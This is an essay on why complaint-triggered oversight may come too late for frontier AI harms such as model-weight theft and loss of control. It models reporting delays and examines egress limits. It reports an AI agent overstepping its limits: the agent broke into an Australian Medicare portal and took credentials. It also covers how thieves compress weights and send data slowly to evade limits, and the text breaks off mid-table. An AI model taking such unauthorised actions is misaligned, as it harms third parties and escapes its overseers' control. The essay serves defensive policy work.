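# Complaint-triggered oversight of frontier AI when harm may be sudden and irreversible

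## How complaint-triggered oversight works and what it assumes

Oversight means that the body that gave an organisation its powers or licence checks what it does. A legislature oversees the agencies that carry out its laws, and a regulator oversees the firms in its industry. The overseer is entitled to act when something goes wrong, but it usually knows less than the people it watches. It can look for problems itself through routine inspection, which political scientists call "police-patrol" oversight, or it can wait until someone reports a problem and then act, which is called "alarm-based", "fire-alarm" or "complaint-triggered" oversight.

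Complaint-triggered oversight takes few resources and works well enough in much of ordinary government. But it assumes that complaints will arrive while someone can still prevent or repair the harm. That assumption is less reliable for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day, because some of the harms people fear from it could be sudden and irreversible.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

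The terms "police patrol" and "fire alarm" come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 paper by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. They argued that the US Congress was already supervising the executive agencies, by a method overlooked by scholars at the time, who often complained that it neglected this duty. The Wilson Center's *Governing in the Absence of Angels* quotes their definition of a police patrol, in which Congress examines a sample of agency activities "at its own initiative", looking for violations to correct. With fire alarms, Congress writes rules that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency is doing and object to it, then waits for their complaints.

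They thought legislators had good reasons to prefer waiting. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) explain in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* that investigations take up the time of politicians and their staff, and that politicians need not spend that time if the people a law is supposed to benefit can easily detect and report a breach. A patrol also wastes effort on places where nothing is wrong and turns up breaches that no voter minds, whereas an alarm reaches a legislator only when somebody minds enough to raise it. Legislators can also earn a constituent's gratitude by fixing the problem. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe committees and their chairs using oversight to look good to voters and interest groups, often in response to such alarms.

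McCubbins and Schwartz believed that complaint-triggered oversight also benefited the public, since laws are often so vague that an inspector cannot tell a breach from a judgement call, and a complaint supplies the details. But legislators' reasons for liking it concern their own time and standing, not how early a complaint arrives.

Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had supposed, so it does much more than wait for complaints. According to Ban and Hill's *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight*, decades of research have not settled whether any of this oversight gives legislatures real control over agencies. People who apply the fire alarm model to another field therefore have a plausible theory of why overseers like it, but not proof that it controls those they oversee.

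### What an alarm needs in order to work

A complaint can help only if someone notices the harm and has both a motive and a channel to report it. The complaint must also arrive while a remedy is still possible, and the overseer must believe it.

Each of these conditions can fail on its own, and the channel is the one that well-meant measures can most easily spoil. Schneier's *Locked Call Boxes and Banned Geiger Counters* describes how American cities used to lock street-corner fire alarms to prevent false alarms, leaving the keys with nearby shopkeepers and policemen on the beat. When the Great Chicago Fire broke out, a neighbour had to run to a drugstore and ask for the key. A history of the fire that Schneier cites gives this as one possible reason the response was slow.

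Legislators may have difficulty knowing which complaints to believe. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) lists three ways a legislator can learn what an agency is doing: monitoring it directly, relying on its own account, or relying on a report from an informed third party. Direct monitoring takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating. The agency has the information but may withhold it, and third parties may mislead the legislator to serve their own interests. If the legislator cannot tell a helpful action from a harmful one, delegating a decision amounts to giving it away, whatever formal powers the legislator keeps.

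In their formal model, an alarm always comes in time, because the legislator acts before an agency's proposed policy takes effect. After the agency makes its proposal, the legislator may spend resources to investigate, listen to an informant, do both, or do neither. The legislator then chooses between the proposal and the existing policy.

An overseer must also be willing to act on a complaint it has heard and believes. Hall and Miler (2008) noted that scholars had learned a lot about the rules that let aggrieved groups sound an alarm, but far less about what makes an individual legislator respond.

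A delayed benefit payment meets all of these conditions. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a man on a disability pension finds in March that his money has not come. He notices at once because the rent is due, and he has every reason to complain. He also has a channel, because members of Congress employ caseworkers. The Fulcrum's *Fixing Congressional Oversight Starts With Caseworkers* (2025) explains that their job is to help constituents navigate the federal bureaucracy. The caseworker can check his story against the agency's records.

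Suppose he complains six weeks late. The agency can still pay the arrears. If forty other people have complained too, the caseworker may realise that the payment software has a fault that would have affected thousands more, and a committee may hold a hearing. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight significantly affects how agencies behave, so the hearing may spare later claimants. The arrears won't get the man his flat back if his landlord evicted him in April, but money can repair most of the harm. The harm also reaches claimants one at a time, so complaints from the first people affected alert the agency to the fault and help protect those it would have reached later.

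### When the first harm is final

Frontier AI developers face at least three risks for which there may be no early victims.

Theft of model weights means copying the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief who has a copy can run the model free of any restrictions the developer placed on its use. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Catastrophic misuse means that people use an AI system to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack.

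Not every such event would be irreversible. Operators might regain control of a system within the hour, and an attack might fail. But an overseer's first serious case could also be irreversible, and a complaint about it would then lack most of what made the pensioner's complaint useful.

Start with noticing. The pensioner's money is missing, but after a weight theft nothing is missing: the developer still has its own copy, and the public, which would bear the consequences, could never see the file anyway. People who will die in a biological attack cannot complain about it beforehand, because they do not know that they are its victims. That leaves the people inside the developer, or close to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the same division of labour in current rules: *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that major regulations and standards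 typically give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems, while users, outside auditors, researchers and incident-tracking bodies add what they can see. An overseer in this position depends largely on the account of the very organisation it oversees, with the weakness that Lupia and McCubbins identified, reticence. (Who has a motive to stay silent, and what to do about it, is a matter for the design of reporting duties.)

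Secrecy further limits the complaints that reach overseers, as Congress has long found with the intelligence agencies. According to an interview in Good Authority, Congress can rely on think tanks and interest groups to fill gaps in its knowledge in other fields, but intelligence work is too secret for them to help. Members also have less incentive to respond to alarms, because they can tell voters little about their work on the intelligence committees. An AI developer must also keep secrets to protect its model weights properly, and each outsider it excludes for security is one fewer person who could raise an alarm.

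Complaints are harder to believe when they rest on warning signs rather than evidence of harm already done. The pensioner can show a bank statement, but an engineer who reports that an unfamiliar account has been reading very large files, or that a model behaved strangely in a test, has only a warning sign, which may have an innocent explanation.

An overseer that learns of a completed theft can punish the negligent, fix the security flaw and protect the next model, but it cannot get the stolen copy back. Better behaviour afterwards does little to help when the first occurrence does the damage. The prospect of punishment still deters some negligence, since a director who expects it will take more care. But McCubbins and colleagues argue that the threat behind a fire alarm works only if overseers can undo what the agency did or punish it for doing so, and here they can only punish. For harms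 of this kind, the alarm has to be triggered by something that happens before the harm.

### Accomplished facts

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast studied a milder version of this problem. In their 1987 article, *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, they argued that politicians use procedural rules to steer agencies towards the decisions they want without watching the agencies or even knowing what they are doing. In their 1989 article, they asked what happens when an alarm works perfectly but comes after the agency has acted.

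They answer with a small model in which three legislators choose a policy with two dimensions, such as how strict pollution rules should be and how far they should favour existing factories over new ones. Each legislator has an ideal point and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point. One legislator, C, is a one-person committee with the sole right to make proposals, and the other two can only vote for C's proposal or for the status quo. C therefore proposes the policy closest to C's ideal that one colleague still likes slightly better than the status quo. That colleague, Legislator 1, votes for it, and it becomes law.

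The agency then carries out a different policy from the one in the law. That policy becomes the status quo, which stays in place if no new bill passes, and this changes what each legislator will accept. C's best available proposal is now one that wins legislator 2's vote, and it differs from the original law. C and legislator 1, who made that law, both end up worse off than if the agency had obeyed. They could not restore their bargain even though they saw the breach at once and had full power to legislate.

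A second version gives the House, the Senate and the President a veto each. If the agency drifts to a point inside the triangle formed by their ideal points, at least one of them prefers the result to the original bargain and will block a correction. If it drifts outside the triangle, all three can agree to correct it, but they are unlikely to restore the original policy.

McCubbins and colleagues concede that the result depends on playing the game only once, and that repeated dealings allow more complicated outcomes. As a real case, they cite the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, into which courts read a duty to prevent significant deterioration of air that was already clean. They say the original coalition could not recover its bargain after that. It could still protect itself against the next surprise, which Congress did in 1977 by rewriting the Environmental Protection Agency's rulemaking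 procedures to require a fuller written record and a clearer statement of the agency's intentions.

They also propose constraining the agency before it acts as the general remedy. Congress can write what it wants into the law when it knows exactly what that is, and can prescribe how the agency must decide when the subject is too technical or changes too fast. It can assign the burden of proof, for instance by requiring a maker to prove a drug safe before selling it, whereas a regulator had to prove a chemical dangerous to keep it off the market. It can also make the agency act slowly and publicly. Under formal rulemaking, an agency must announce that it is considering a change and invite comments, often publish a provisional rule and invite more, hold a hearing at which interested persons can cross-examine witnesses, and set out the evidence for its decision and its reasons for rejecting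 the alternatives. The policy changes only after these steps. In this view, the delay is worth the burden it places on everyone because it gives politicians time to step in while the old policy still stands.

Politicians still learn of trouble from their constituents. Advance procedure only ensures that constituents hear of the agency's plan before the agency carries it out, so they can raise the alarm earlier.

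The case for constraints in advance is, if anything, stronger for AI. The accomplished facts in the 1989 article are political, and a legislature with enough votes could reverse any of them, whereas no majority can recall a stolen file. But requiring notice works only for things that somebody decides to do. A developer can give notice before it trains a larger model or moves its weights to a new data centre, but nobody will give the overseer notice of a theft or of a system slipping out of its operators' control. Procedure can govern the decisions that make such events more or less likely, but the overseer needs other signs of the events themselves.

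### An alarm between governments

States have occasionally built fire-alarm oversight into treaties. When the United States, Canada and Mexico concluded the North American Free Trade Agreement, environmental groups feared that freer trade would tempt the three governments to stop enforcing their environmental laws. The governments added a side agreement, the North American Agreement on Environmental Cooperation (NAAEC). Raustiala (2004) studied the agreement's citizen submissions process in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*.

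Any person or non-governmental organisation based in one of the three countries could allege that any of the three governments was "failing to effectively enforce" its environmental law, so a Mexican group could complain about Nova Scotia. A permanent secretariat decided whether to ask the government for a response and, after reading it, whether to recommend a "factual record", a detailed account of the matter. If it did, the Council, made up of the three environment ministers, had to approve the preparation of the record by a two-thirds vote, and it voted again on whether to publish the result. Two of the three ministers were enough to approve a record, so the accused government needed one ally to block it.

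Raustiala counts 43 submissions but only nine completed factual records since the process began in 1995 (elsewhere in the article he gives 47 and ten, as of February 2004). The secretariat could not make recommendations or even conclude that a government had broken its promise, and no sanction followed. Some complaints still led to change. After the record on a pier at Cozumel, in Mexico, observers reported that the reef had become a protected area and that the developers had scaled down the project. Raustiala thinks it is too soon to judge the process by such results, and that the best evidence of its influence is how the governments responded to it. In 2000 they considered curtailing it but backed off when environmental groups protested. They later passed resolutions that narrowed the scope of several records. A body made up of the parties it oversees can therefore weaken a complaint process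 without abolishing it.

On Raustiala's reading, the three governments chose a fire alarm because American environmental groups wanted one and the Clinton administration needed their goodwill to get the trade agreement through Congress, not because it was the best instrument.

He does think that alarms suited pollution. Knowledge about pollution is spread among many people, who often pick it up while doing something else. People who fish in a river, for example, see when the catch changes. The evidence also remains in place. He observes that police patrol the streets because criminals run away, while fire departments can wait for a call because "fires do not run away or burn out without a trace". He hypothesizes that alarms suit problems where information is dispersed and the evidence remains, but not those where few people know and a violator can quickly hide the evidence. His example of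 the latter is the secret development of chemical weapons, for which states agreed on inspections.

By that test, the three AI risks look more like the weapons than the river. Few people can see inside a frontier developer, a copied file can be sent abroad quickly, and someone planning an attack with a model's help will try to leave no trace. Misuse is a partial exception, because a supplier or a bank may notice some of the preparations.

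### A laboratory that several governments own

Imagine that several governments jointly own a frontier AI laboratory. A director runs it day to day, and a council with a seat for each member government oversees it. This laboratory is the running example from here on because it combines the difficulties described so far. It must keep secrets, so few outsiders can raise an alarm. Its overseers are also its owners, like the ministers on the NAAEC Council, and may not welcome a complaint that embarrasses them. They also disagree among themselves. Suppose the director trains a more powerful AI model than the council authorised. Before the training run, every member might have voted against it. Once the model exists, two or three of them may prefer to keep it, and a vote to delete it would then fail, as the model with the House, the Senate and the President predicts.

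An example of a theft from this laboratory, with invented dates, introduces the remaining terms. On the 1st of the month, an intruder uses a stolen password to enter the laboratory's network. On the 9th, the intruder begins copying the weights of its best model, and on the 11th finishes transferring them out of the laboratory.

The strange log-in on the 1st is a leading indicator, an observable sign that tends to appear before a harm. The 11th is the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent or undo the harm. The warning window is the time from the first observable sign to the point of no return, here ten days. If the laboratory's security staff take a week to make sense of the log-in and the council hears of it on the 8th, three days of the window remain. Those three days are the lead time. The response time is how long the council needs, once informed, to decide and to make its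 action effective, which includes convening, voting and having someone cut the connection. If that takes five days, the council acts two days too late to prevent the loss of the weights, even though the alarm was accurate and the council was diligent.

If the copying had failed on the 10th because the intruder's connection broke, the laboratory would have had a near miss, an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. Under purely complaint-triggered oversight, the council might never have heard of it, because nobody would have suffered a loss to complain about. A rule called a pre-harm trigger would address this by requiring a report when a dangerous event occurs, whether or not anyone has yet been hurt. The director would then have had to tell the council about the password theft itself.

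## Working out whether a warning can come in time

In the invented theft, the delays added up to twelve days, but the warning window was only ten. For any alarm, D is the sum of the delays between the first observable sign and the moment the overseer's action takes effect, and W is the warning window. The alarm can prevent the harm only if D is shorter than W, however accurate the report is.

### Six delays

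Somebody has to notice the sign, report it, read the report, check it, decide what to do, and do it.

| Delay | Runs from | Runs to | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The sign appears, for example in a log | A person sees that it may matter | Whoever holds the logs, usually the developer |
| Reporting | That person sees that it may matter | Somebody sends a report to the overseer | The developer's staff, managers and lawyers |
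| Reading | The report goes out | Someone working for the overseer reads it | The overseer, though the sender chooses the address |
| Checking | Someone reads the report | The overseer is confident that the sign is real | The overseer, with evidence that the developer often holds |
| Deciding | The overseer is confident | A person or body with authority chooses an action | The overseer |
| Acting | The choice of action | The action takes effect | Usually the developer's staff, who can reach the switches |

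Time spent noticing, reporting and reading reduces the lead time, while time spent checking, deciding and acting makes up the response time. D is therefore shorter than W if and only if the lead time is longer than the response time.

An overseer that reforms only its own habits can shorten the reading, checking and deciding. The other delays depend largely on the developer.

The delays add up only where one step has to wait for another. Staff can start to fix a flaw while colleagues are still checking how serious it is, which shortens D. Checking is the only delay with a clear benefit, since an overseer that skips it will shut things down by mistake.

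### The Medicare portal

One case shows how long these delays can be. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. The model was working as an agent, so it could take actions such as browsing websites on its own. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account of what happened. OpenAI had set the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had difficulty finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. It gained non-public access to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, which the agency Services Australia runs. It also ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files.

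Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, after another 29 days, at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email on the afternoon of Friday 11 September, about 36 hours after it arrived. Staff began to validate the report after the weekend, on Monday the 14th, and confirmed the vulnerability on the 15th. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of it nine days after the email.

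About 92 days therefore passed before the people who could direct a national response heard of the entry. OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83 days.

The direct harm was minor. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the portal holds non-sensitive information and that there was no evidence of access to personal information or of a wider compromise of the agency's network. But the vulnerability was still present when Services Australia tested for it in September, so anyone else who found it over the summer could have used it to do something worse. An alarm could still have prevented any such later harm, but not the direct harm.

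An alarm had much less chance of preventing the entry itself. Before the agent turned to the portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If those attempts came only minutes or hours earlier, only an automatic cut-off could have responded in time. There may have been earlier signs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the nonprofit lab Transluce found that swarms of agents, which it linked to OpenAI, had probed the same institute and two American sites in May and June. Nobody has established that this probing was connected to the Medicare entry. If it was, the first sign appeared before 19 June and the total delay was longer than 92 days.

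OpenAI said it let 29 days pass between its own record and its email because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had since learned it was "better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age, 2026, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

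Waiting can prevent a hasty, mistaken notice that sends an agency looking for a break-in that never happened, but in this case the extra month did not produce a full account. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, whereas the company's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Services Australia could also have started work without a full account, as long as it knew which page had the vulnerability.

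Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to notify the government and called it unacceptable that the company had written to a public mailbox. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the incident when they met earlier in September. The complaints about the delay and the mailbox are fair, but the government was not quick either. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency first asked for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian.

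### Which delays a better rule would have cut

A reporting deadline would have cut the 29 days, and Australia is considering one. A rapid review of the incident recommended that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and the government accepted the review's recommendations in full, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome such a regime. Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would have given notice of any such breach "within a matter of days or sooner", as Pearlman reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

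The government could have shortened its own nine-day delay with routine administrative rules. It could have given developers a contact available at any hour, had somebody on call to test reports at weekends, and told Services Australia to pass reports to the national officials the day they arrived, marked as unconfirmed. Waiting for confirmation took five days, and the news then took about four more to reach the prime minister's office.

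None of this would have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't start until somebody discovers the incident. OpenAI found the Medicare entry only because it began reviewing its earlier training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in July. Without that break-in, discovery might have taken far longer than 54 days. Services Australia would probably not have found the breach on its own, since Kwon agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

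A reporting deadline that starts on discovery can even make matters worse, because a developer that does not look has nothing to report. To speed up detection, a rule has to require monitoring as well as reporting. It could require the developer to monitor its agents' network traffic as they work and to alert a person whenever an agent tries to get past an access control. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and paged its staff for urgent review. If that is right, the 54-day delay would shrink to hours. An overseer could test the claim by staging a harmless intrusion and timing the response.

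### When nobody knows how long the window is

In practice, an overseer seldom knows how long it has to act, so it has to estimate how likely its response is to come in time.

The simplest assumption is that the point of no return is equally likely to arrive on any day, however many days have already passed. Suppose that the window lasts 30 days on average. The chance that it closes on any given day is then about one in 30, and the chance that it is still open the next day is 29 in 30. After 92 days, the chance that it is still open is 29/30 multiplied by itself 92 times, or a little over 4%. If the window can close at any moment, and not just once a day, this becomes the exponential distribution. With a mean window of m days and a total delay of D days,

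chance of being in time = exp(−D/m),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With m = 30 and D = 92 the chance is about 5%. With D = 3 it is about 90%.

In the Medicare case, the window can represent the time until someone hostile found the same flaw. The 30-day mean is invented, but it lets us compare reforms. Each row below changes only the delays it lists.

| Change | Total delay | Chance of being in time |
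|---|---|---|
| None | 92 days | 5% |
| The government takes 1 day instead of 9 | 84 days | 6% |
| OpenAI reports after 1 day instead of 29 | 64 days | 12% |
| OpenAI notices after 1 day instead of 54 | 39 days | 27% |
| All three | 3 days | 90% |

Together, the three reforms raise the chance of a timely warning by about 86 percentage points, although their separate gains sum to only about 31. Each day saved multiplies the chance by the same factor, so it adds little when the chance is small. At a total delay of 92 days, saving one more day adds about a sixth of a percentage point, while at three days it adds about three points. An overseer that speeds up one step and sees little improvement should therefore not conclude that speed is useless, because another long delay may be keeping the gain small.

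Rearranging the formula shows that, for a warning to be in time with probability p, the total delay must be no longer than m × ln(1/p), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90% chance, the limit is roughly a tenth of the mean window. If the total delay equals the mean window, the chance is only 37%, because 63% of exponential windows are shorter than the mean.

For the joint laboratory, suppose that the window between a suspicious log-in and the loss of the weights lasts ten days on average. With the original twelve-day delay, the council acts in time in 30% of cases. If staff must report an unexplained log-in within a day, the total delay falls to six days and the chance rises to 55%. If a duty officer can also cut the connection within another day, without waiting for a vote, the delay falls to two days and the chance rises to 82%. To reach 90%, the whole process would have to take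 no more than about 25 hours.

### When the formula misleads

The exponential assumption suits dangers that arrive from outside at random. Strangers who scan websites for security holes do not coordinate, and a hole that has survived for a month is not obviously closer to discovery than it was on the first day. The assumption suits the theft of model weights less well, because a thief makes progress. An intruder who has copied half the weights is much closer to finishing than at login.

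Progress of this kind makes windows cluster around their average. For example, a theft might have three stages that each last ten days on average, so that the mean window is again 30 days. If the length of each stage is exponentially distributed, a three-day response is in time in more than 99% of cases and a 92-day response in about 0.5%. The simple formula underestimates the first figure and overestimates the second.

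The error is more dangerous when the average covers two very different kinds of incident. Suppose that nine incidents in ten are over within an hour and the tenth takes 300 days. The mean window is still about 30 days, so the formula gives a three-day response a 90% chance of coming in time, when the true chance is 10%. A 92-day response also has a 10% chance, so an overseer that cut its delay from 92 days to three would gain nothing. Anyone who uses the formula should first sort incidents by how fast they can unfold, then work out the chance for each kind separately.

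The mean is the least certain number in the calculation. Nobody has a long record of stolen frontier models or escaped AI systems from which to estimate it, and even the Medicare figures are consistent with very different values. Bot Mutiny reports that The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, examined archived versions of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had enabled guest access. If the agent used that route, the hole had been open for 15 months by June 2026 without any known hostile use. Such holes may usually stay undiscovered for a long time. With a mean of 300 days instead of 30, even the 92-day delay would have been in time in 74% of cases. But it is also possible that somebody had used the hole and nobody noticed.

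Finally, the delay and the window may affect each other, although the formula treats them as independent. An intruder who sees staff resetting passwords has a reason to hurry, so clumsy checking can shorten the window as well as use up time. The overseer's own delay also varies. OpenAI's email arrived on a Thursday, and a report that arrives before a long holiday may wait longer. For a harm that can happen only once, an overseer should calculate D for the week when it would be slowest to respond, since an intruder can choose when to strike.

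### Three ways an alarm fails

A warning can fail because there is no sign that anyone could observe, because the sign comes too late for even the fastest response, or because nobody acts on a sign that comes in time.

A shorter reporting deadline doesn't help when there is no observable sign to report. The remedy is to create signs, for instance by logging every access to the weights or recording what agents do on the internet. Whether a sign is observable depends on who is looking. Services Australia could have seen the agent's requests, but on The Record's reading the portal's code sent statistics queries to a guest address that needed no password, so the requests may have looked like ordinary traffic. OpenAI had records of what its agent was doing and why. Where nobody can create a sign, the overseer has to rely on routine inspection or advance approval.

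A sign that comes too late to use calls for a different remedy. Suppose that the joint laboratory's first sign of theft is a large outgoing transfer that will finish in 40 minutes. Even if the log works and the staff are awake, the council cannot meet in time. The laboratory can look for an earlier sign, such as the strange log-in. It can slow the harm, such as by limiting how fast any file can leave the building. Or it can have a machine cut the connection without waiting for people. OpenAI chose to remove the opportunity altogether. Smalley and Greig quote its statement that it now blocks live internet access in these research environments and serves its models stored copies of web pages instead.

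When a warning comes in time and nobody acts, what is missing is a person with the duty to act. Better detection does not help and may do harm by adding to the unread reports. OpenAI's security team had a written record of the Medicare entry on 12 August, but four weeks passed before anyone told the agency that could fix the vulnerability. The remedy is to specify who must report, who must read the reports, what each must do and by when, and what happens if the overseer makes no decision.

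The three failures look the same from outside because in each case the harm happened and the overseer had not stopped it. To tell them apart, an investigator can first check whether any record shows a sign before the point of no return. If none does, the problem is the lack of a sign. If there was a sign, the investigator can then compare the time from that sign to the point of no return with the shortest total delay the people involved could have managed. If the time was shorter than that delay, the sign came too late. If it was long enough, somebody failed to act. An overseer can make the same checks after near misses, which are likely to be more common than disasters, and in staged exercises before anything has gone wrong.

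A shorter delay improves only the chance of being in time. Suppose that 60% of dangerous incidents produce an observable sign, that people act on 80% of the signs they receive, and that the chance of being in time is 90%. If these chances are independent, the alarm prevents the harm in 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 43%, of cases. Cutting the overseer's total delay to zero would raise this only to 48%, while making 90% of incidents observable and keeping the three-day delay would raise it to about 65%.

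## Warning signs of model weight theft

Developers have more control over the warning window for weight theft than for the other two AI risks. A frontier model's weights fill a very large file, and the developer can limit how fast data leaves its network. With a low enough limit, a theft takes more than a week instead of an afternoon.

### Why a complete copy is final

Theft of model weights becomes irreversible once a complete, usable copy leaves the developer's control. The thief can then keep duplicates in several countries, so police who seize one computer have not recovered the model. If the developer encrypted the weights, the copy becomes usable only once the thief also has the key.

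*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that someone who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use it. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent for about 750 words of output. The architecture, which is the design that the weights fit into, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from them.

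The developer's filters and monitoring don't apply to a copy that runs elsewhere, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out. The copy keeps the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but the new holder can remove that tendency with further training, which Anthropic expects to be easy.

After a theft, a developer or an overseer can still warn other developers, who may have the same security flaw, and protect likely targets. The developer has its own copy of the model, so it can find out what the model would help an attacker do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, for example, the developer can use it to find flaws in hospital and power-grid software and have them fixed before the thief exploits them.

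Investigators can also look for the computing power needed to run a stolen model. Large models run on specialised chips, and cloud companies can check whether an unknown customer is running something that resembles the stolen one. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding a forensic watermark in the weights, an inexpensive way to show where a recovered copy came from.

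These measures can limit the harm after a theft mainly when the thief needs scale or time. Someone who wants to run thousands of copies of the model needs many chips and may attract attention. But a government with its own data centres doesn't need a cloud company, and a terrorist group may want only a few answers from the model.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights in 2025 or 2026. That is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

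### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed in bits per second. Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) at 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

A thief may not need to move the whole file. RAND notes that a model often still works well when each of its numbers is stored less precisely, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. It advises developers to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size. Brown and colleagues found that thieves could cut the copying time from months to days by shrinking the weights before sending them. The last column of this table applies RAND's tenfold reduction.

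| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years | 29 years |

In the invented theft from the joint laboratory, the copying began on the 9th and ended on the 11th, and the council's action would have taken effect on the 13th. If the effective size of the weights had been 100 gigabytes and the laboratory had limited outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, the copying would have lasted until the 18th, five days after the council's action would have taken effect.

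An overseer can also calculate the highest safe transfer limit from its own response time, by dividing the effective size of the weights by the total delay, counted from the start of copying. For 100 gigabytes and a twelve-day delay, the limit is about 0.8 megabits per second. If the delay falls to two days, the limit can rise to about 4.6 megabits per second.

A limit on how much data can leave a data centre works whatever method the thief uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. But the limit also restricts legitimate users, who need the model's answers. English text takes roughly six bytes a word, so 1 megabit per second carries about 20,000 words a second. That is plenty for a laboratory that serves only its own researchers, but far too little for a public service with a hundred million users.

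Whether such limits are practical was one of the most disputed questions in RAND's interviews. Some experts thought they would prevent theft with little harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be ineffective and greatly disrupt legitimate use. Developers have since started to try them. In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits on traffic out of the systems that hold its weights, along with software that can block suspicious traffic. It said the limits were not yet low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected, but that it expected to reach that point. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that developers could set lower limits with less harm to legitimate use by compressing their models' answers, since text compresses well and weights generally do not.

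*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit on outgoing data, built into the hardware and low enough to prevent weight theft even if nobody notices the attempt. The preliminary draft aims to make protection against the most capable states possible by 2028 or 2029. The proposal assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the model has to send, so the limit would not work for small models if they became dangerous.

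### What a traffic limit does not stop

A limit on network traffic does not stop a thief from carrying the weights out of the building on a stolen drive. It may even create an opportunity for theft, because the draft standard requires any transfer above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, which makes whoever carries the media a target. A limit at one site also does not protect a copy held elsewhere, for example by a cloud partner.

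A patient thief can stay below the limit on transfer speed. Sending the weights at a tenth of that limit takes ten times as long, but the transfer is easier to mistake for ordinary traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) therefore recommends combining limits with strong identity checks, rapid withdrawal of access and a rule that every outgoing message must answer an incoming request.

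A model's capabilities can also be stolen without access to its weight file. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of another developer's model. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA said that six China-based AI firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation produces an imitation rather than a copy, and it requires only the answers the model gives through its ordinary interface. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that attackers may also be able to reconstruct approximate weights through that interface over time.

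Techniques for building a model leak even more easily than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 RAND report, observes that weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, while the techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival who learns them still has to pay for the training, but the leak will not trigger network traffic alarms.

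### Which signs come first

The times in this table are rough judgements, since there are too few known thefts to measure them.

| Sign | Who is likely to see it first | Time left before the loss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
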